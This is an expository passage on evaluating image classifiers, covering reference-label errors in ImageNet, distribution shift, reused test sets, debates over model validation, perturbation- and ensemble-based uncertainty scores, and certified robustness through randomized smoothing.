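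Pignet and colleagues introduce a second metric, UQ-C-index, for a different purpose. It replaces "right or wrong" with the probability that the model did not assign to the true label. Scores do better on this metric when they flag inputs where the model assigned its probability to something other than the best possible answer.

The same test works for a stability check if answers that change under perturbation count as uncertain and stable answers count as certain. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, stability has an AUROC of 0.59 for the classifier's first version and 0.51, barely better than chance, after the retraining that made the classifier more consistent.

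### Wrong and disputed labels

All these scores are calculated as if the reference labels were correct. The best-known test in image recognition is the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 photographs that each have one of 1,000 labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel them all. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images needed several labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One image labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labeled as a Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder, a similar-looking American snake. The team confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

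Errors on this scale can matter far more than sampling error. If 12% of the labels in a test are wrong and the measured accuracy is 87%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 99%. It is 75% if the classifier repeats every wrong label, and 99% if it classifies every mislabeled image correctly, in which case nearly all its apparent mistakes are right answers that the test marks as wrong. Adding more images with equally bad labels does not narrow this range.

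The effect on ImageNet was smaller. Volkov and colleagues report that the new labels raised accuracy by up to 1.2% for supervised models and by 5–6% for language models that accept images. Part of any gain comes from more lenient scoring, because a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of an image's valid labels. The supervised models gained less, possibly because they had learned from ImageNet's training labels and picked up some of the same mistakes.

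Label errors are more common among the images that classifiers appear to get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found 1,892 ImageNet validation images on which 66 supervised classifiers all disagreed with the label. Of those that new annotations could settle, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% across the whole set. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. The disagreement persisted on eight new random crops of each image, where the classifiers gave the original label only 0.7% of the time. A tester who trusted the labels would have recorded all of these as consistent errors.

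This is a particular problem for "hard" benchmarks, whose makers often keep only the images that current models misclassify. According to the new annotations, 32% of the ImageNet images in one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, have no correct label among the accepted answers.

Researchers can check test labels by relabeling the whole set or a random sample large enough to estimate the error rate, but the new labels also contain errors. Guo compared two independent relabelings of ImageNet, which agreed on whether the original label was right for 86% of images. The share of original labels judged wrong was 11.1% in one and 15.7% in the other. In an earlier study by Volkov's group, annotators reexamined difficult images that the language model GPT-4o had labeled differently, and in about half the cases they adopted its label or added it to their own.

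Some images have no single right label because informed people disagree about them. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) instead uses the distribution of people's answers as the reference. If 60% of annotators say "wolf" and 40% say "husky", the ideal output gives those labels probabilities of 60% and 40%. A classifier that answers "wolf" with 99% confidence is therefore overconfident, even if the official label is "wolf".

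### When the cases change

A test result applies to cases like those in the test. Distribution shift, a difference between the test cases and those in use, can make the result misleading even when every label is correct. The simplest kind is a change in how common each class is. Baygin and colleagues consider a classifier that correctly classifies 80% of positive cases and 90% of negative ones. Its positive predictions are correct 88.9% of the time if half of all cases are positive, but only 0.8% of the time if 1 in 1,000 is positive, even though its accuracy on each class is unchanged.

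Other shifts change the inputs, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a satellite's sensor gets noisier. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 large networks for satellite images on nine datasets. Good calibration on clean images did little to predict calibration under shift, and where calibration became much worse, the models were consistently overconfident. Their mean accuracy was 29% or less when simulated sensor noise was above the second severity level.

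The best method for correcting confidence may also change from one dataset to another. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven such methods by ECE for eight medical models that process images and text, first on data like the training data and then on data from elsewhere. For most of the eye-disease models, the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero or negative. With those models, a hospital that picked the best method on its own scans would have little reason to expect it to be the best at another hospital.

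More data from the original source does not help with distribution shift. Haußmann and colleagues describe such shift as uncertainty about where a model is valid, and note that resolving it typically requires new data, recalibration or knowledge of the new domain. They add that most methods of quantifying uncertainty are calibrated only for independent cases from the same distribution, so their uncertainty estimates may not rise when the inputs change. The direct solution is to label a sample of the new cases and validate the classifier again. Researchers have also tried to estimate accuracy under shift without labels, which requires further assumptions.

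### Test sets that are no longer new

A test set loses its value when information from it reaches the developers or the training data. The classifier may have trained on copies of the test images, or on other photographs of the same animals. Developers may also try many versions and keep the one with the best test score. Suppose that 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 87%. On 1,000 images, their scores will vary by chance with a standard error of about 1 point, and the best of 20 independent scores will be about 2 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller when the versions make mostly the same mistakes, because their scores then differ less.

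*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes the same problem in groundwater models. Hydrologists would fit a model to half of their data and then compare it with the other half, which they called "verification". The model usually matched the other half poorly, so they adjusted it again. Oreskes and her colleagues conclude that this second step was just more parameter fitting.

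Developers can avoid this by keeping a separate set of labelled cases for a single final test. Researchers cannot reserve a shared benchmark in this way, but they can collect a new one. Guo notes that all models were less accurate on new test sets collected with ImageNet's procedure. Years of tuning against the old set might explain some of the drop, but slightly harder photographs in the new sets would also lower accuracy.

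### Can a model be validated at all?

Oreskes and colleagues object more generally that no one can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They use "verify" in its everyday sense of showing that something is true. They argue that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where every component is known to be correct. Groundwater models are open because they depend on rock properties that nobody can measure everywhere and on assumptions that may fail.

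A successful prediction does not prove that a model is correct. Concluding that a model is correct because it matches the data, as a correct model would, is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Different models can produce the same output, and errors can cancel, as they did when a crude time step brought the drag-free skydiver model close to the right distance. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that compared forecasts with what later happened, and none of the models had predicted accurately. They conclude that observations can only confirm a model, and only by degrees, and they suspect that the same is true of many models in artificial intelligence.

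The same logical point applies to classifiers. If a park's cameras photograph wolves only in winter, a classifier that recognises snow and one that recognises wolves may get the same score, and no number of winter photographs will show which one recognises wolves.

Rykiel accepts that a match with data cannot prove a model's scientific content, but denies that validation has to do so. A model is valid if it meets stated performance requirements in a stated context, whatever its internal mechanism. By this standard, the classifier that recognises snow could be valid for a winter survey. If the survey continues into summer, the context changes and the testers have to validate the classifier again, but the winter result still holds. Following the ecologist Hal Caswell, Rykiel adds that the same model can be valid for prediction and refuted as a theory.

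This reply seems right about the word "validation", since its definition in computational science already includes the intended use. The risk in going from tested cases to new ones remains, but it varies a great deal. The National Research Council compares two ways of forecasting the next day's high temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. On 90% of days, the National Weather Service was within 6°F, while repeating the current day's high was within 14°F. The council calls this assessment relatively straightforward because there were so many forecasts to compare with measurements. Testers of a classifier that sorts thousands of similar photographs a week also have many predictions to check, and random sampling gives them a margin of error. A model of how one nuclear waste site will behave far in the future has no comparable record, and this is the kind of model that worried Oreskes and colleagues.

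Because no human could follow every step of a large computation, philosophers have also asked when people are justified in trusting its result. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) answer with a view they call computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The person does not need to inspect every step, and the process does not have to be infallible. Durán and Formanek say that much of their argument about simulations extends to other uses of computers.

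Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They rank verification and validation above expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own. In robustness analysis, researchers look for a result shared by several models that differ in structure. Changing the parameters or starting conditions of one model does not count, so retraining the same network with new random seeds would hardly meet this requirement.

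Stability alone does not make a classifier reliable in this sense, because reliability depends on how often its answers are true. Computational reliabilism therefore still needs reference labels. Durán and Formanek also require that the evidence for reliability come from reliable sources, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. For an image classifier, the people who labelled the test images are the next source whose reliability must be shown.

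## What do uncertainty scores based on perturbation measure?

In the invented example of 1,000 images, the tester disturbed each image once, and the check caught 30 of the classifier's 130 errors. Developers who want a finer signal disturb the classifier or its input many times and turn the spread of the answers into an uncertainty score. The score requires no labels, but it can only reflect what differs between the runs.

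Suppose a classifier calls a husky on snow a "wolf" because nearly all the wolves in its training photographs stood on snow. A score based on spread can flag this mistake only if some runs rely less on the snow.

### Four ways to produce spread

The simplest method perturbs the input. The developer makes perhaps 100 copies of the photograph, adds random noise or applies augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), runs the trained classifier on every copy and counts the labels. The weights stay fixed, so the classifier keeps everything it learned in training. The husky still stands on snow in nearly every copy, so the answer stays "wolf". This method can expose mistakes that depend on small details of the image, but not mistakes that the classifier makes on every copy.

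In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) estimate the probability that an accidental disturbance, such as a measurement error, would change a given prediction. They state that their method ignores whether the original prediction is correct. One of their examples is an insurer that rejects a customer and wants to show that slightly different details would have led to the same decision. The insurer could show this even if the rejection was a mistake.

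A second method adds noise to the weights. The developer draws a random number for each weight, multiplies it by a noise level σ, adds the result to the weight and runs the same photograph through the altered network. After many repetitions, the spread of the answers shows how much they depend on the exact weights. The altered networks are all close to one trained network, so mistakes they all make produce no spread.

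Monte Carlo dropout also starts from one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and developers normally stop using it once training ends. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on, run the same input several times, and use the average output as the prediction and the variance as its uncertainty. The image and the trained weights stay fixed, and only the choice of active units changes, so the variance can't reveal a mistake that the network makes whichever units are active.

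Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, put one dropout layer just before the last layer of a network that sorts simulated images of munitions into four classes. They ran each image through the network 100 times with 10% dropout. The layers before the dropout layer gave the same output on every run, so repeating the runs could not recover a feature those layers had missed.

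They then altered a picture of a grenade by amounts too small for people to notice but designed to mislead the network. The original, which the network classified correctly, had a variance of 0.222. One kind of attack made the network classify the picture as a landmine and raised the variance to 2.454 or more. The weakest version of another attack made the network classify it as a projectile, with a variance of only 0.278. A noisy image that the network classified correctly had a variance of 0.839, so a threshold low enough to flag the "projectile" error would also flag a correct answer. These results come from single images, so they show that the method can miss errors but not how often it does.

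A developer builds an ensemble by training several networks from different random seeds, using the same images, labels and network design. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) contrasts dropout, whose versions all come from one "parent model", with ensembles, whose members share only a "parent architecture". Separately trained members can learn quite different solutions, so they tend to disagree where the training data are consistent with several answers. But if snow separates wolves from huskies in the training photographs, every member can learn to rely on the snow instead of the animal.

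Some developers also give each member a different random sample of the training images, a technique called bagging. This perturbs the data too, but all the samples come from the same collection, with the same snow and the same labelling mistakes.

### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the labels. For probabilities p_k, it is H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, in bits. It is 0 when one label has all the probability and 1 when two labels have half each. For an ensemble of M members with average prediction p̄, the entropy splits into two parts:

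H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The first part is the average entropy of the members' own predictions. Researchers usually treat it as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the cases themselves, as when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to identify. The second part, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. Researchers use it to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

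The table shows the formula applied to three five-member ensembles that classify the husky photograph. The only labels are "wolf" and "husky".

| Probability of "wolf" | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% from all five | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 95% from three, 5% from two | 59% | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 59% from all five | 59% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

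All three ensembles wrongly answer "wolf". In the second, the members are split three to two, and the mutual information is 0.69 bits, high enough for the photograph to be sent to a reviewer. In the first, the members make the same confident mistake, so the mutual information is zero and the total entropy is low. If the photograph showed a wolf, the first ensemble would be right, but every number in its row would stay the same because the formula does not include the true label.

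The third ensemble has the same total entropy as the second, but its members agree that the case is unclear. A reviewer who sorted photographs by mutual information would therefore rank this case last, tied with the first ensemble's. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared mutual information with other measures of disagreement calculated from the same sets of predictions. They found that no way of representing the disagreement was best under every measure.

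### Errors that every member shares

Statisticians split a model's expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the randomness in the true values. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training run to the next, and bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the truth. In the skydiver example, varying gravity gave a spread of about 0.5 m around an answer that was 146 m too high. If 0.5 m is the standard deviation, the variance is 0.25 m² and the squared bias is about 21,300 m².

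An ensemble's spread estimates only variance. Training 50 networks instead of five gives a more precise estimate of the answer they converge on, but does not bring that answer closer to the truth. Shared bias is therefore the counterpart of model-form error. The skydiver runs all left out air resistance, just as the ensemble's members all trained on photographs that did not separate wolves from snow. Shared labelling errors can have the same effect. If annotators called every husky on snow a "wolf", all the members would learn to do the same, and their answers would be scored as correct on a test set labelled by the same people.

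Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete for this reason. They trained an ensemble on artificial data in which the true curve swings rapidly at one end, where there is almost no noise. The networks all smoothed over the swings in much the same way, so the epistemic estimate was low where the predictions were systematically wrong.

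The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was too high in the same place. Each network also predicted the size of the noise, which it learned from its errors. If a network misses the curve by 0.6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it learns a variance of about 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.37, when the true noise variance is 0.01. A user might conclude that the data are too noisy for any model to do better, when a better model would remove most of the error. This is a one-dimensional example with numerical predictions, chosen to make the effect visible, but the argument also applies to classifiers.

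Jiménez and colleagues add that most methods capture only part of the variance. Changing the seed shows how the result depends on the training procedure, but not how it would change with different training data.

van Leeuwen, Chiu and Yang (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning*, make a related criticism. None of the usual methods based on dropout, bagging or ensembles allows for errors in the training data or in the new input. They built a method that does, and applied it to a network that predicts how quickly cloud droplets merge into drizzle. Errors in the training and testing data contributed most to the uncertainty, followed by errors in the input and imperfections in the network. Variation in the weights, which seeds and dropout are meant to capture, contributed least. The ranking may differ for photographs, which people can often label more reliably than instruments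 can measure clouds.

Spread also depends on the size of the network. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that ensemble members disagree less as the networks get larger, and suggests that a large network already works like an average of many smaller ones. If each member were the average of k independent networks, the variance between members would fall by a factor of k. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by dividing large networks into varied sub-models. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports that, on small colour photographs, ensembles and dropout both gave low uncertainty scores to large networks trained on few examples, which should be the most uncertain. A drop in spread with a larger network is therefore weak evidence that it has learned more.

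To expose a shared error, a developer has to change something the members have in common. For the wolf classifier, the developer could add photographs of wolves in summer and huskies on snow to the training set, or test the existing ensemble on such photographs with correct labels.

### Errors near a boundary

Perturbation finds errors more reliably near the boundary between two labels. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Consistency Calibration* with points drawn from two overlapping clouds, labelled 0 and 1. They trained a network on a million points from each cloud, made 100 noisy copies of each test point, and recorded the share of copies that the network assigned to each label. Because they had designed the clouds, they knew the true probability of each label at every point. At the best noise strength, the shares differed from these probabilities by 0.3 percentage points on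 average.

The match occurs because the true probability of a label and the share of noisy copies that keep it both follow an S-shaped curve as the input moves away from the boundary. With the right amount of noise, the two curves nearly coincide. This requires the network's boundary to be in the right place, which two million training points ensured. For a classifier that has learned to recognise snow, the same procedure measures how close the photograph is to the boundary between snow and no snow.

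In *ClaudesLens*, a bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Al Shaar, Ekström and colleagues (2024) tested three classifiers on photographs of handwritten digits: a simple linear model, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. They added noise to the image or the weights, ran each image ten times, and calculated the entropy of the ten answers. They expected low entropy to indicate a correct answer, and wrote that "a lack of deviation from the model's predictions indicates no error".

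With mild image noise (σ = 0.1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1), answers with higher entropy tended to be wrong more often. The correlation between entropy and correctness was about −0.46 for the linear model, −0.41 for ConvNeXt and −0.32 for the transformer. The thesis combines this correlation and accuracy into one score, from which one can recover both.

At σ = 10, the noise completely obscured the digits. Accuracy on the noisy images fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, and the correlation nearly vanished. The transformer gave almost every image the same label, so its entropy was close to zero even though about 90% of its answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that the models default to a few labels when the input has no meaning.

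This extreme case violates the usual assumption that a perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged, since nobody could have read those digits. The errors were also on the noisy images rather than the originals. But a user who saw only the entropy would have had no warning of them.

Weight noise failed in the opposite direction. At σ = 0.1, the linear model kept about 90% accuracy, and its correlation was −0.65, stronger than the −0.46 under image noise at the same level. The same weight noise reduced the two larger networks to guessing, with high entropy on most images. A noise level that works for one classifier can therefore fail for another, and Al Shaar and colleagues needed the labels to find this out.

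### Consistency calibration

Tao and colleagues go further and propose an alternative definition of calibration based on stability under perturbation. They call a classifier perfectly calibrated if its confidence in each label equals the share of perturbed copies to which it assigns that label, so its predictions on those copies replace the true labels. The constant classifier would be perfectly calibrated under this definition if it answered "cat" with 100% confidence every time.

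Their practical method is more defensible than the definition. A network calculates a raw score, or logit, for each label, then converts these scores into probabilities. Consistency calibration adds random noise to the logits 1,000 times, records which label scores highest each time, and uses each label's share of these wins as its new confidence. Tao and colleagues choose the type and strength of noise by minimising the expected calibration error on a validation set, so the method uses the true labels, which the definition leaves out.

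The choice of noise level largely determines the result. Suppose there are two labels and "wolf" leads "husky" by 2 points. If the noise added to each logit is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, "wolf" wins 99.8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 it wins 92% of the time, and with 2 it wins 76%. The unlabelled photograph gives no basis for choosing between these standard deviations. With two labels and a fixed noise level, a bigger lead always means higher confidence, both before and after the adjustment. The method can therefore correct overconfidence in general, but it cannot give a wrong answer with a big lead lower confidence than a right answer with a small one.

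With the noise tuned in this way, the method works well by the usual definition of calibration. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, it cut the expected calibration error from 4.34% to 0.78% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds, the error fell from 17.52% to 1.25%. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by one number, reduced the errors to 1.38% and 5.71%, respectively. Accuracy hardly changed. Tao and colleagues found that, among answers with more than 99% confidence, the top label usually had a smaller lead when it was wrong, which explains why noise lowers the confidence of wrong answers more.

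Another measure, the negative log-likelihood, got worse. It heavily penalises giving the true label a very low probability. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it rose from 96 to 141, while temperature scaling lowered it to 95. One likely reason for the rise is that a label gets a probability of zero if it is never predicted in 1,000 draws, even if it is the true one.

Tao and colleagues also tested a version that needs no tuning. It disturbs the image with the same random crops and flips as in training, and it too reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-10. When they used stronger colour changes and blurring, accuracy fell and the calibration error rose sharply. They could tell the helpful disturbances from the harmful ones because the test images had labels.

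### Ensembles and dropout under distribution shift

Uncertainty scores would be most valuable when the inputs change, because old test results then stop applying. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of separately trained networks (a "deep ensemble") and BatchEnsemble, which saves memory by sharing one set of weights among its members, each of which rescales them slightly. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the ordinary test images and on heavily corrupted versions, across five seeds. The disagreement figures are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are closely related to mutual information.

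| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted | Disagreement, ordinary | Disagreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 0.323 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.037 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The deep ensemble's disagreement rose almost fivefold on the corrupted images, and this increase served as a warning. The deep ensemble also had the lowest calibration error, though its confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. BatchEnsemble misclassified 45% of the corrupted images while its members hardly disagreed. In a separate test on handwritten digits, Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members had nearly identical weights and gave nearly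 identical answers.

That result may not hold for BatchEnsemble in general. Zamyatin and colleagues trained smaller networks for less time than the method's inventors had. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble matched or beat deep ensembles on some datasets of tables rather than images. On shifted data from Adult, a census dataset, it had the best uncertainty scores of all the methods tested. A developer can check a particular ensemble by measuring how often its members disagree on unusual inputs. If they almost never disagree, their agreement is little more informative than a single network's answer.

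The type of network matters too. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested programs that locate objects in images on ordinary photographs, then on tattoos and other unusual depictions. On tattoos, Faster R-CNN's detection score fell by about 76%, and its entropy nearly doubled, from 0.796 to 1.569. RT-DETRx's score fell by about 69%, but its entropy barely changed, so a user relying on entropy would have noticed Faster R-CNN's failure but probably missed RT-DETRx's.

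### Robustness quantification

One can measure how wrong a model would have to be before its prediction changed, instead of estimating how uncertain the prediction is. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) does this for classifiers that learn a joint probability p(c, f), the probability that a case has both class c and features f. It mixes the learned distribution p with an arbitrary distribution p*, giving (1 − ε)p + εp*, and looks for the smallest ε at which some choice of p* changes the prediction.

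The most damaging p* puts all its probability on the runner-up class with the observed features. Let p₁ and p₂ be the joint probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up. The answer stops being secure when (1 − ε)p₂ + ε = (1 − ε)p₁, which gives:

ε = (p₁ − p₂) / (1 + p₁ − p₂)

For p₁ = 0.06 and p₂ = 0.01, ε is about 0.048. If there are only two classes, the classifier's confidence is 0.06/0.07, or 86%. For a much rarer combination of features, with p₁ = 0.0006 and p₂ = 0.0001, the confidence is still 86%, but ε is only about 0.0005, so a far smaller error in the learned distribution could change the answer. Robustness can therefore distinguish cases with the same confidence, but it cannot detect a large error that the classifier learned from wrong labels, because those labels also widen the gap between p₁ and p₂.

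Detavernier and De Bock first tested the idea on artificial data with three classes and four features. They trained simple classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 examples, with varying amounts of distribution shift, and ranked 1,000 test cases from most to least reliable. They used two robustness scores and five uncertainty scores, three of them based on ensembles. With 100 examples and no shift, both kinds of score performed about equally well. With fewer examples or more shift, the robustness scores remained better at ranking correct predictions first. Their performance dropped considerably only when the smallest training sets were combined with the strongest shift.

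Robustness scores had less of an advantage on real data. In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) used records on subjects such as credit, health and solar flares, without the added shift. They removed cases one by one, starting with those a score rated least reliable, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining cases over all stages. By this measure, entropy beat the general robustness score in 11 of 14 comparisons. A second robustness score, designed for the type of classifier they used, beat entropy in six.

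Detavernier and De Bock also combined the two approaches by taking a weighted average of each case's position in the two rankings. Combining entropy with the general robustness score beat both in eight of the 14 comparisons and usually came close in the rest. On breast tumour data, the average accuracy rose from 0.9968 for entropy alone to 0.9978. They set the weights using labelled training data, which gave entropy 53% of the weight for the tumour data and all of it for the census data.

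## Does a proof that a prediction is stable show that it is right?

Running a classifier on 100 noisy copies of a photograph tests only those 100 disturbances, not the ones an attacker would choose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an attacker can usually find a change too small for people to see that makes a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. A robustness certificate is a proof, or a guarantee with a small stated chance of failure, that the classifier gives the same answer under every disturbance up to a stated size.

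### Local robustness verification

In local robustness verification, a researcher tries to prove that the classifier's predicted label stays the same within a certain distance, or radius, of an input. The distance is usually either ℓ∞, the largest change to any one pixel, or ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on proofs that a prediction is stable. A complete verifier either proves stability or finds a counterexample, but doing so is NP-complete for the most common type of network, so complete verification is too slow for large ones. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they may return "unknown".

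Developers can also build a network so that the proof is almost free. They limit its Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that its scores can change per unit of change in the input. With ℓ2 distances, the top label's lead over the runner-up can then shrink by at most √2 × L per unit, so the answer can't change within a distance of

(top score − runner-up score) / (√2 × L)

If L is 1 and a husky photograph scores 5 for "wolf" and 3 for "husky", the certified radius is 2/√2, or about 1.41. The calculation uses the two highest scores, whichever labels they belong to.

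### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the classifier on them, and takes the most common label as the answer. The certificate applies to this new "smoothed" classifier rather than the original one.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

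R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 because a normally distributed variable has a 99% chance of falling below 2.326 standard deviations above its mean. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of that size could alter 100 pixel values by about 30 of the 255 grey levels each.

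The proof is based on the worst classifier that fits the observed probabilities. With two labels, that classifier has a flat boundary, and the most damaging change moves the image straight towards it. Moving the image a distance d in that direction lowers the top label's share of the noisy copies from 99% to Φ(2.326 − d/0.5), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At d = 1 the share is still 63%, and at d = 1.16 it reaches 50%, where the vote could flip. Without further knowledge of the classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius.

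The exact probabilities are unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and 100,000 more to calculate a lower bound on p_A, then set p_B to 1 minus that bound. If the bound was one half or less, the procedure abstained. They allowed a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies got the top label, using the lower bound instead of the observed 99% would reduce the radius in the example by only about 0.02.

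### Certificates for wrong answers

The formula for the certified radius does not use the true label. If 99% of the noisy copies of the husky photograph are classified as "wolf", the certificate guarantees the answer "wolf" for every image within 1.16 of the photograph. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything gets an even larger radius at the same noise level. All 100,000 noisy copies of each image get the same answer, so the radius is about 1.9, the largest that the procedure can certify.

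Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, use a similar constant classifier to make this point. They state that a certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is correct or that nobody has attacked the input. If an attacker altered the husky photograph by less than the certified radius before it reached the classifier, the original would have received the same label. A larger change may have turned a correct "husky" into "wolf", and the altered photograph can still get a certificate.

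Brau and colleagues likewise write that certification, as they define it, shows that a prediction is "stable", not that it is "correct". They say that certifying correctness would require access to the truth while the model is in use, and that "no current paradigm comes close".

Certificates don't refer to the true value because it may be unknown, whereas a user can always calculate the model's own prediction. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) certify that a prediction will stay within a chosen tolerance of the model's prediction for the undisturbed input. They tested the method on a network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. If such a network estimated the angle as 30° when it was really 50°, a certificate with a tolerance of 5° would guarantee an answer between 25° and 35°, which excludes the true angle.

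### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate of at least a given radius. This adds validation against reference labels. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet photographs. Their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 had an accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49%. Their best classifier for a radius of 3 had an accuracy of 44% and a certified accuracy of 12%.

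Certified accuracy does not measure how many wrong answers also had certificates. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) report both the share of ImageNet photographs with a certificate and the certified accuracy. The difference is the share of photographs with certified errors. They used randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 on ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer that classifies each noisy copy after another network removes the noise.

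| Radius | ResNet-50: certified | ResNet-50: share of certified answers that are wrong | Transformer: certified | Transformer: share of certified answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 23.8% | 91.8% | 35.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 17.4% | 79.0% | 30.1% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 12.9% | 68.4% | 24.6% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 9.7% | 59.8% | 19.4% |

A larger radius is evidence of correctness here, since the error rate among ResNet-50's certified answers falls by more than half between the first row and the last. But error rates at the same radius differ between models. At a radius of 0.75, the transformer has more certificates than ResNet-50, and the share of them that are for wrong answers is twice as high, which can't be learned from the certificates alone. Some of the answers counted as errors are probably correct, because some of ImageNet's reference labels are wrong.

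The pattern also appears in text. Zargarbashi and colleagues took a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics and certified its answers against edits to the articles' words. About 5% of the answers certified against one edit were wrong, compared with less than 1% of those certified against five. But only 15% of the articles had a certificate for five edits.

The main proposal in the same paper is to replace the certificate with a substitute that needs one noisy copy of an image for the certification decision, instead of almost 2,000. The developers tune the substitute so that its "false-approval rate" is at most 5% on average. They can do this on unlabelled images because a false approval is an approved answer that a disturbance has changed. For ResNet-50 at a radius of 0.14, the measured false-approval rate was 2.3%, but 13.5% of the approved answers were wrong.

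### Equal accuracy with unequal certificates

A network's accuracy is an equally poor guide to its stability. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks, identical except for their random seeds, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They ran a leading verifier on each network with the same 100 test digits, allowing up to five minutes per digit to prove that no change of up to 0.007 per pixel would alter the network's answer.

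The networks' accuracy averaged 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The share of digits with a proof of stability averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. A user choosing between these networks by accuracy would have had almost no idea which ones were provably stable.

The contrast is partly due to the study's design. Le and Cao stopped training each network once its accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept the accuracies close together. They also chose a range of radii in which certification goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, where small differences between networks matter most. At a radius of 0.006, the mean certification rate was 81.6%, with a standard deviation of 22.3 points. If the verifier ran out of time, the digit counted as uncertified even if the answer was stable, so part of the spread may reflect how hard each network was to analyse.

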